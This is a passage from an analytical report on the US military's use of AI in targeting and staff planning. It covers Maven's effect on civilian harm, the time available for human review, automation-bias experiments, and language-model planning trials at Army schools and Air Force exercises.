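| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain than it looks, because 1 in 7 of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine. Four or five more harmful strikes in the earlier period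 would have closed the gap.

The death toll also depends on which incidents are counted. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, while *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That page counts only strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out, so the analysis seems to draw on a wider set of allegations.

Shabibi names several other changes from about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. According to experts cited by The Intercept (2020), the looser standards may also have led the military to count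 more dead civilians as combatants.

Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. By that count, the largest increase came in 2017, and Maven arrived only in December of that year. The special operators there then disconnected the software for a time, so some of the strikes in the "after" period probably did not involve it. The "before" period is also an imperfect baseline because it already includes about nine months under the looser rules.

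It would be fairer to compare those nine months with the period after December 2017, but the nine months probably include too few strikes to support a conclusion. The analysis shows that civilian deaths did not obviously fall after Maven arrived. It can't show that Maven caused the rise, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it did. He writes that AI's role is almost impossible to establish across enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

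The article included no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply gives no figures for Somalia. The military's statements from the time are not much help as a check either. US Africa Command once maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, while Amnesty alleged 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The command had also said that a strike in April 2018 killed five "terrorists", but later admitted that it had killed a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported.

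### How better detection could protect civilians

One Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Lewis and Ilachinski do specify how, starting from what went wrong in about 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm that CNA had analysed. In about half the incidents, the people whom the military attacked as the target were themselves civilians, although the US military in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians mostly died near a genuine target. Better identification might help in those cases, but a more precise bomb would not.

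Another leading cause of harm in recent US operations was that people or vehicles moved into the area unseen just before a strike. Drone operators often zoom in during the last moments, which narrows their view. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that monitors the surroundings and warns the operator when someone appears. The shepherd whom Maven found in under a second is an example. They also suggest software that detects when the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one analysts first identified, or when a new car has appeared beside a building since the military estimated the likely harm to civilians.

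This is a strong argument, because computers are good at monitoring a whole screen without fatigue. It is strongest for passers-by and switched vehicles, where the software only has to detect that something is there or has changed, and weaker where someone must decide whether a man in a car is a fighter, as at Barisha.

A warning about civilians needs a different threshold from a target alert. A false alarm about a target can present a farm truck as a threat to someone with the authority to destroy it. A false warning about civilians usually causes a delay, but failing to detect civilians can lead to a death. A commander should therefore accept many more false alarms from the civilian warning. A military that buys detection software to find more targets won't necessarily get software suited to warning of civilians. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military seeking to field tools for their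 value in reducing civilian harm.

Some supporters claim more than the evidence supports. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, a Maven team member wrote that they would have lived if the effort to put AI on military drone feeds had not been delayed. Maven had played no part in that strike. Lewis and Ilachinski, who also analyzed a drone strike in Kabul, concluded only that such tools might have prevented the harm.

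The military could test such claims with footage it already has. Analysts could run a model on recordings of past strikes with known outcomes, including strikes that killed civilians and strikes that did not, and count the useful and false warnings. They should compare the results with cheaper remedies. In Afghanistan, for instance, drone crews learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire.

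A test in real operations would need a log of every strike that showed whether a detection started it, which model produced the detection and whether any civilian warning appeared. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules and in similar terrain, ideally while some units had the software and others were still waiting for it. Lewis and Ilachinski measure relative risk as the share of strikes that harm civilians, and they warn that it also changes with the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. Researchers would also need to count total deaths, because if better detection halved the deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent.

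The military does not appear to keep a log of which strikes used AI in targeting. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that computer vision helped to find targets for that night's strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

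Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The 104 strikes in the title are the command's own count for the year to the end of November.

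## Choosing weapons, and how speed affects human review

Once a target has passed its checks, a headquarters still has to decide what to hit it with, when, and whether the strike is worth making. The Maven Smart System helps mainly with the first two decisions. It ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, as in the earlier truck example, and an officer picks one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system also proposes a direction of attack and a munition. After the strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

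Staffs used to do most of this by hand. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* presents the journalist Shashank Joshi's account of the usual sequence. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff then write orders for the units. MSS compresses several of these stages, so the weaponeer may spend less time matching munitions to targets and more time checking the matches.

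Time, distance and fuel determine how soon an aircraft can strike, but not how much harm its bomb will do to people nearby. Suppose the jet at the top of the list carries only a large bomb, while a drone that would arrive three minutes later carries a small missile. If a family lives next to the target, the commander may well prefer the drone. The commander also has to weigh the risk to a pilot, the remaining stock of a scarce missile and the other tasks the aircraft could be doing, and may decide against any strike. The legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them, and that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons.

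If a damage report wrongly records that a bunker survived, the bunker may go back on the automatically generated target list, and a second strike could hit people who have come to help the wounded. Whoever approves the second strike should therefore look at the images the damage report was based on as well as the new entry on the list.

### What the Scarlet Dragon exercises measured

CSIS says the "most striking" public measure of MSS's effect on productivity comes from Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now runs three times a year, according to a Department of War account. Soldiers practise the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets.

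Probasco reported that the corps, using MSS, could match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise, to learn how the Army and its suppliers built the software. They deliberately left out details of how an operational system works, so the study doesn't define "performance" or give figures for how many targets each cell handled, how long it took or how many mistakes it made.

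The two headcounts may not be comparable either. The 20 people worked in the targeting cell itself, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the earlier one. A fair count for MSS would add the company engineers who sat beside the soldiers and the people elsewhere who maintained the data feeds and trained the models. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the 20 people were taking part in an exercise, where the organisers know what every practice target is.

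*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. This looks like a mistake, because the hundredfold difference in Probasco's comparison is in the number of people.

Even so, software could plausibly replace most of a staff whose main job was moving data between systems. Army leaders want to go further and hope that firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people made all these decisions alone, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

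### The strike totals from Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury with the help of MSS, according to CSIS, which calls this ten times what was possible before the platform existed. CSIS doesn't say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said MSS had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Harper reported. That is an average of about 342 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

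These totals count every target struck, whether it was the right bunker, a decoy or an abandoned building. They don't measure how many people died or how much of the damage affected Iran's ability to fight. The White House maintained that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Defense One reports that Joshi sees "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war.

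The totals also do not isolate the software's contribution, because the pace of an air campaign depends partly on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how quickly the enemy's air defences fail.

Knowing how many proposed targets officers rejected would help in judging the human review. If they examined 1,300 proposals on the first day and rejected 300, the review was clearly changing decisions. If they examined 1,003 and rejected three, either nearly all the proposals were sound or the review was a formality, and someone would have to recheck a sample to find out which.

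### How much time a reviewer has

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day means one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers on duty round the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target. This is only an illustration. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, and staffs had prepared many of the targets before the war, so some reviews probably took place weeks earlier and under less pressure. (Early preparation has its own danger, since the information can go out of date. It apparently had for a school in Minab, Iran, that a US cruise missile strike hit on the first day of the war.)

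The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Workload | Reviewers on duty | Time for each review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day, all approved by one commander | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 targets a day, one review each | 10 | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day, three reviews each | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 6,500 alerts a day, of which 1,000 are real targets | 10 | 2 minutes |
| 342 targets a day, one review each | 10 | 42 minutes |

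The third row allows for separate checks of the intelligence, the weapon and the law. The fourth row uses the invented detection model from the section on finding targets, in which only 15% of alerts were correct. Reviewers also spend time rejecting false alerts, and a count of targets struck doesn't include that work. All of these figures are averages. Strikes tend to come in waves, so reviewers would have less time in the busiest hours.

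Adding reviewers helps with the earlier checks, but it doesn't give more time to the one officer with authority to approve the targets. A commander who personally approves 1,000 targets a day has 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours. In practice the commander must delegate the authority, approve targets in batches or rely on the checks that others have made.

### Do people defer to the software?

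Fourteen minutes may be enough for a reviewer who looks for evidence, but it helps little if the reviewer has already decided to trust the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest tests of both, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from partly hidden features whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. Each participant did ten trials, some without advice.

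Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials in which they had the chance. They were more likely to do so when the trial was harder or the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. With AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity may therefore be riskier than none, which could matter for MSS, whose number of users doubled in eight months. But the differences are small, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

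#### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. The totals behind those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated the chance of following it at about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

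They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is open to doubt because the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If 236 cadets did five easier trials each and got AI advice in four of every nine, they would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms.

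The result on wrong advice is more solid, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, but say they can't prove this. In their model, a person's background in AI had no significant effect. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice trials right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't adjust for every difference between cadets in 2025 and civilians in 2022.

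Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true. But an officer who hears that MSS has proved itself in combat may rely on it more, even if the latest version of a model was never trained or tested on the terrain on the screen.

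#### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a more realistic set-up for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close copy of an AI system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky found no automation bias in the data, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

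The experiments measured willingness to approve strikes, so it is hard to say whether the reluctance was wise. An officer who distrusts every recommendation will avoid some terrible mistakes but also reject some good intelligence.

More detailed information about the recommendation removed the gap between software and human sources. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), presents such explanations as a way to encourage more thoughtful evaluation. But *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw just its answer and confidence. Buyers of software with an "explain" button should ask whether it helps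 reviewers catch more errors.

#### Shoot or don't shoot

Two other experiments tested decisions closer to the moment of firing, and their results conflict. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, put 81 Australian officer cadets in charge of a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those that computer vision produces, a mix of right and wrong ones.

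The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. In one set of clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and the cadets did much worse with the camera. Treated as an ordinary logistic model, the published estimates imply correct decisions about 93% of the time for the rifle but only about 29% for the camera in the clearer footage. The lack of a significant effect is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because correct labels could have prevented many errors and apparently did not. Dobos and colleagues suggest that many cadets may have ignored the labels because they had been warned that the labels could be wrong.

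In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a deliberately uncertain visual task. They reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

The findings may conflict because the participants had different evidence available. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had good reason to doubt what they had seen. MSS users face both situations. An analyst watching a clear video of a man with a shovel can easily overrule a label, but an officer looking at a database entry for a building that nobody has filmed recently has nothing to check the entry against.

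The aircraft experiments may also understate how far a headquarters would defer. Participants answered before receiving any advice, whereas an MSS analyst usually sees the yellow box first. The advice was also often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Catching an error in the 400th recommendation of a shift, after 399 good ones, is therefore harder than anything these experiments tested. However, no lives depended on the answers in the laboratory, and real officers may take more care.

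### Failures in the field

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the software that tracked aircraft and identified them as friendly or hostile. They describe a cascade of human and machine errors, which the Army made more likely by normally leaving the system on its automated settings. A crew that follows such a practice isn't necessarily showing automation bias, since its superiors have already decided how much to trust the machine. Testing how individuals respond to advice would miss errors that result from the practice itself.

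Operators can also err by distrusting software. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training people simply to distrust software would therefore be a mistake. The 18th Airborne Corps offers a better model. Probasco found that its operators switched algorithms off when they noticed the algorithms' accuracy falling.

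The best-known claims about hurried review come from reporting on Israel's war in Gaza. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of a +972 Magazine investigation, the Lavender system gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a reader quoted on Schneier's site, repeats reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At 20 seconds per target, one person could review 37,000 targets in about 206 hours.

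Israel rejects this account. The military says Lavender is a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence and complements the usual ways of identifying enemies, according to Sharma's summary in the *Journal of Defence Studies*. It also says that its assessments of civilian harm follow the law of armed conflict, the NZ Herald reported. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* adds that Israeli military lawyers must approve every target, whether a person or an AI proposed it, even if there are hundreds in a day.

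Kahn and colleagues also think that the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post to argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The limits on civilian deaths also seem to have loosened. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told reporters that in 2014 the military would accept one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, said the figure in the recent war was about 15 for a low-level militant.

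If that is right, longer reviews would have changed less than one might hope, because a careful officer with an hour for each target would still approve a strike expected to kill 15 civilians if the rules allowed it. The Israeli case can't establish how Americans use MSS, which runs under different rules and in 2026 mainly helped to strike military sites and equipment, whereas Lavender scored individual people. But it gives an investigator reason to ask how long each review took and what standard the reviewer applied.

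### The argument over speed

Speed is easiest to justify against targets that may soon move. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and the soldiers it is aimed at benefit from every minute a headquarters saves. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that officials also valued striking Iran's forces too quickly for them to recover.

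Many targets don't fit that description. The White House total included 1,450 industrial sites, and factories don't move. Some of the more than 2,000 command-and-control targets were presumably buildings too. Speed may help overwhelm an enemy by hitting everything at once, but that is a reason to *launch* many strikes together, and the reviews could have taken place beforehand, without hurry.

Supporters also argue that software frees people to think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI can take over technical details and leave staff more time for larger questions, such as whether a strike complies with the law. Whether this happens depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves.

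Drew Cukor recalled that staffs once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software removed all of the gathering and the number of targets stayed the same, analysts would have roughly 33 times as long to think about each one. With ten times as many targets, they would still have about three times as long as before. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. If those two gains multiply and the headquarters uses all of the speed to strike fifty times as many targets, analysts would have about two-thirds as long for each one as they did before the software.

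Critics think that speed tends to weaken human review. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank paper, argues that people can't easily verify recommendations under time pressure, and that the software has already narrowed the choices before a person sees them. Defense One argues that in Iran, Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame for the Minab strike, so the strike is weak evidence that the software was at fault. The pace could still be a problem, because a human error in a database does more harm if nobody has time to find it.

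Shereshevsky's main worry is that AI could let armies cause far more destruction without breaking a rule, even if every review were perfect. A human staff might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 in a year. Armies have long held back partly because they lacked the means to attack everything the law allowed, and AI could remove that limit. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and acknowledges that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software.

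### Keeping the review effective

A rule that nobody may approve a target in less than ten minutes, for example, would be easy to write and audit. It would prevent 20-second approvals, but a reviewer could open the record, turn to something else and click "approve" when the time was up. The rule would also need an exception for troops under fire, and headquarters should count how often officers use it.

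Limiting how many targets each reviewer handles per shift would also protect review time. At 15 minutes a target, one reviewer can handle at most 48 in a 12-hour shift. If the limit were 40, a headquarters that wanted to strike 1,000 targets a day would have to staff 25 reviewer shifts or strike fewer targets. Commanders will resist this more than any other remedy, because a shortage of reviewers would reduce the number of targets struck, which is the one number they report to their superiors.

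Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest writing limits on software-assisted strikes into law. One version would presume such a strike unlawful if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. Applying either rule would also require a record of which strikes used the software, and the military does not appear to keep one.

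An independent second look does more to find errors, and the headquarters should hide both the first reviewer's decision and the software's label from the second reviewer. The research that Kahn and colleagues review favours designs that make people verify the software's output for themselves. But with ten reviewers and 1,000 targets a day, a second look at every target cuts the time for each review from 14 minutes to seven. A headquarters short of staff could limit second looks to targets near civilians and a random sample of the rest.

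Some checks need not depend on the reviewer. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* argues that militaries should take precautions at every stage, including some outside the human operator's control. For example, a platform could keep a building out of the approval queue unless a person had confirmed its use within the past six months.

Logging reasons takes little effort and is mostly useful afterwards. The reviewer writes a sentence naming evidence for the target other than the software's label, and the platform records how long the file was open. Free text works better than a menu because people soon learn to click the same entry every time. However, a tired reviewer can paste "confirmed on imagery" just as mechanically. Reviewers should also log rejections. Otherwise, an investigator sees only the approved targets and can't tell whether anyone ever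 rejected one.

To find out how many errors reviewers miss, which none of these measures shows, a headquarters can plant errors among the real recommendations, such as a farm truck labelled as a launcher, and count how many the reviewers catch. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* stresses that a test must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the headquarters should also include launchers that are known to be correctly labelled.

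The test needs enough planted errors to estimate how often reviewers miss them. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. With 100 planted errors and no misses, the limit falls to about 3%. The planted cases also need a block that stops them from reaching a weapon, which is a good reason to begin in exercises. Scarlet Dragon takes place three times a year, and its organisers could run the same planted errors at 20 targets an hour and at 200, then publish how many the reviewers caught at each speed.

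## Planning and staff work with language models

Choosing a target and a weapon is a small part of what a headquarters does. Most of its officers spend their time turning orders from above into plans for the units below. The Army does this through the seven-step military decision-making process, in which the staff devises several possible plans, called courses of action, and the commander chooses one. Because much of the work is reading and writing, a language model could help with nearly all of it.

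| Step | What happens | Where a language model can help |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | The staff reads the order from above and warns its own units | Extracting tasks, limits and deadlines; drafting the warning order |
| Mission analysis | The staff works out what the order requires, what it has and what the enemy may do | Summarising reports; querying data; drafting estimates |
| Course of action development | The staff devises several plans | Drafting options |
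| Course of action analysis | The staff tests each plan in a war game | Playing the enemy; asking awkward questions |
| Course of action comparison | The staff scores the plans against agreed criteria | Drafting the comparison |
| Course of action approval | The commander chooses | Preparing the briefing |
| Orders production | The staff writes and sends the order | Putting the plan into the required format |

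Staffs can use GenAI.mil or the language-model tools in the Maven Smart System (MSS) for this work. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a newer Pentagon system, Agent Network, which launched in June 2026. Agent Network continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. People still select the targets.

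### A brigade's trial in Louisiana

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in April 2026 while it fought a skilled mock enemy for ten days at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Its commander, Col. Ryan Bell, described the results to reporters, and Wright (2026) published the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*. Each staff section had built its own bot and trained it on Army doctrine and the brigade's procedures.

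Three captains on the brigade's staff wrote an account for the Modern War Institute. They thought the most important use of AI was in drafting orders. The plans officer stood at a map and described a defence aloud for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours. This kept it within the Army's rule that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates.

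Bell said the order for the defence went out 72 hours early, so the battalions could rehearse and put in every planned obstacle. The defence held. But the brigade had also trained for a year and hid its command posts so well that the enemy never found them, so AI alone does not explain the result. The timings are also approximate. Bell said the brigade could issue a warning order in under half an hour, while the captains said it took up to an hour.

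The captains saw the tools give units the wrong designations, invert phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate movement) and invent plausible names for control measures that did not exist. Some travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, but that doesn't show how many others, if any, they missed.

Another bot processed more than 25,000 reports from drone sensors in ten days, or one every 35 seconds. No staff could have read them all, so the brigade had to rely on the bot's picture of the enemy. To find out how reliable that picture was, someone would need to read a random sample of the reports and count the important ones the bot left out.

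The brigade did not let AI devise courses of action or write the commander's intent, the short statement of what an operation must achieve. Bell said the brigade set the first limit because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains argued that only a commander can decide where to concentrate forces and how much risk to accept. Better models may overcome Bell's objection but not the captains', which is about who must answer for the decision.

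### Why a fluent answer is harder to check

When computer vision software draws a box around a truck, a reviewer has one claim to check, and the evidence is inside the box. The reviewer may still get it wrong. A page of a plan written by a language model may contain 40 claims about distances, units, timings and supplies, and the evidence for them is in other documents.

If each of those 40 claims has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, about a third of such pages will contain at least one mistake. A reviewer who spends a minute on each claim needs 40 minutes to check the page, which is longer than the brigade's tool took to draft an entire order.

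A language model's errors are also hard for a reviewer to spot from the writing. A tired officer who is unsure of something often leaves a gap or a question mark, but a language model can write an invented figure as smoothly as a real one, usually without the confidence score that comes with a computer-vision label. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a paragraph that leaves out a risk still reads well.

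How hard a draft is to check depends heavily on the task. The plans officer in Louisiana could compare the draft with what he had just said and consult the transcript if he was in doubt. An officer who asks a model how much fuel a battalion will need has nothing similar to check the answer against.

### Tests at Army schools

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a test at the Command and General Staff College, the Army's school for mid-career officers. Fourteen students did a mission analysis largely by hand, while two others used AI agents they had built on Army Vantage. The larger group took about five hours (roughly 70 person-hours), and the pair took two (four person-hours).

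The pair's briefing scored 60% for "equivalence" to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. The agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but their briefing lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because of gaps in their instructions. A score of 100% meant an exact match with the human product, so an agent would have lost marks for correcting a student's mistake. The article does not say who scored the briefing.

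In November 2025 the US Army Command and General Staff College tried AI in war-gaming, the fourth step of the planning process. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that 32 students completed nine turns in a day, at about 20 minutes each, compared with about two turns in a game run with dice. More turns let a staff explore more of what might go wrong, but only if the model's outcomes are realistic, and Hauck gives no figures on that. For example, a model that always underestimates how long it takes to cross a river would repeat that error each turn.

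The Army War College, which teaches senior officers, had worse results with Donovan, a planning system from the company Scale AI. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them in a May 2025 war game. The contract did not fund further development, so the problem was not fixed.

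*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a second game that July, when Donovan was running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked it for a plan and got one that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The evidence is anecdotal, as Wilcox and Metcalf say, but it shows how a first draft can keep shaping a discussion after people have found its flaw.

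The mission-analysis agents ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, which, like GPT-4o, is now far behind the best models. A current model can write and run a short program to calculate a movement table, and many can draw a usable diagram, so the failures in arithmetic and graphics are probably a poor guide to a system bought today. The player's deference is still relevant, because a better model gives people more reason to defer. No model can account for a shortage that nobody has entered in the data.

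### Courses of action made by machine

The most impressive figures for AI planning come from the Air Force, which ran three two-week trials in Las Vegas in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies wrote software alongside military personnel, then tested it on simulated battle problems. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, staff in the first trial made decisions seven times faster with the new tools.

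In the second trial, software and people matched weapons to targets. A Space Force general told The War Zone that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Some of the software's options would not have worked, for example because they used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

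Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, with accuracy "on par with human performance", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case, the Air Force found that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, someone would have to find about 90 invalid solutions in every 300.

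The third trial produced the most widely quoted result. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best system were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were viable.

The Air Force's battle management experiment compared the best of several AI tools with human planners in general, under conditions that were hard for the planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave the planners unfamiliar problems, unfamiliar data and one hour to work. Most of the planners had trained for air operations, but some problems involved ships or electronic warfare. The company with the winning tool had cleaned up all the data and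 spreadsheets beforehand. Col. John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

"Viable" is also a modest standard. It means a plan could work with the available fuel and forces, though it may still lose to a clever enemy. One participant called some of the output "80% solutions". The third trial does not show that the companies had solved the problem with cloud cover, because the simulation did not fully include weather and the organisers introduced its effects by hand.

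The Air Force has not named the companies, so it is hard to compare these results with Bell's experience. The winning tool may have used a language model only to read the briefing and ordinary software to plan routes and fuel. If so, Bell could be right about language models and the Air Force could still be right about its planning tools. The Air Force announced in September 2026 that it had completed its latest DASH trial. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes how the trial worked but doesn't settle the question, because it gives no performance figures.

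The Army Research Laboratory introduced the Army's own experimental planner, COA-GPT, in 2024. A commander gives it the mission as text or images, and the software supplies a language model with relevant doctrine and returns courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). The laboratory took a newer version to a large Army experiment in California in July 2026, where leaders could direct it by drawing on a shared map. Drawing may partly address Bell's complaint, since an arrow on a map is less ambiguous than a sentence about a hill. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives no results from the experiment.

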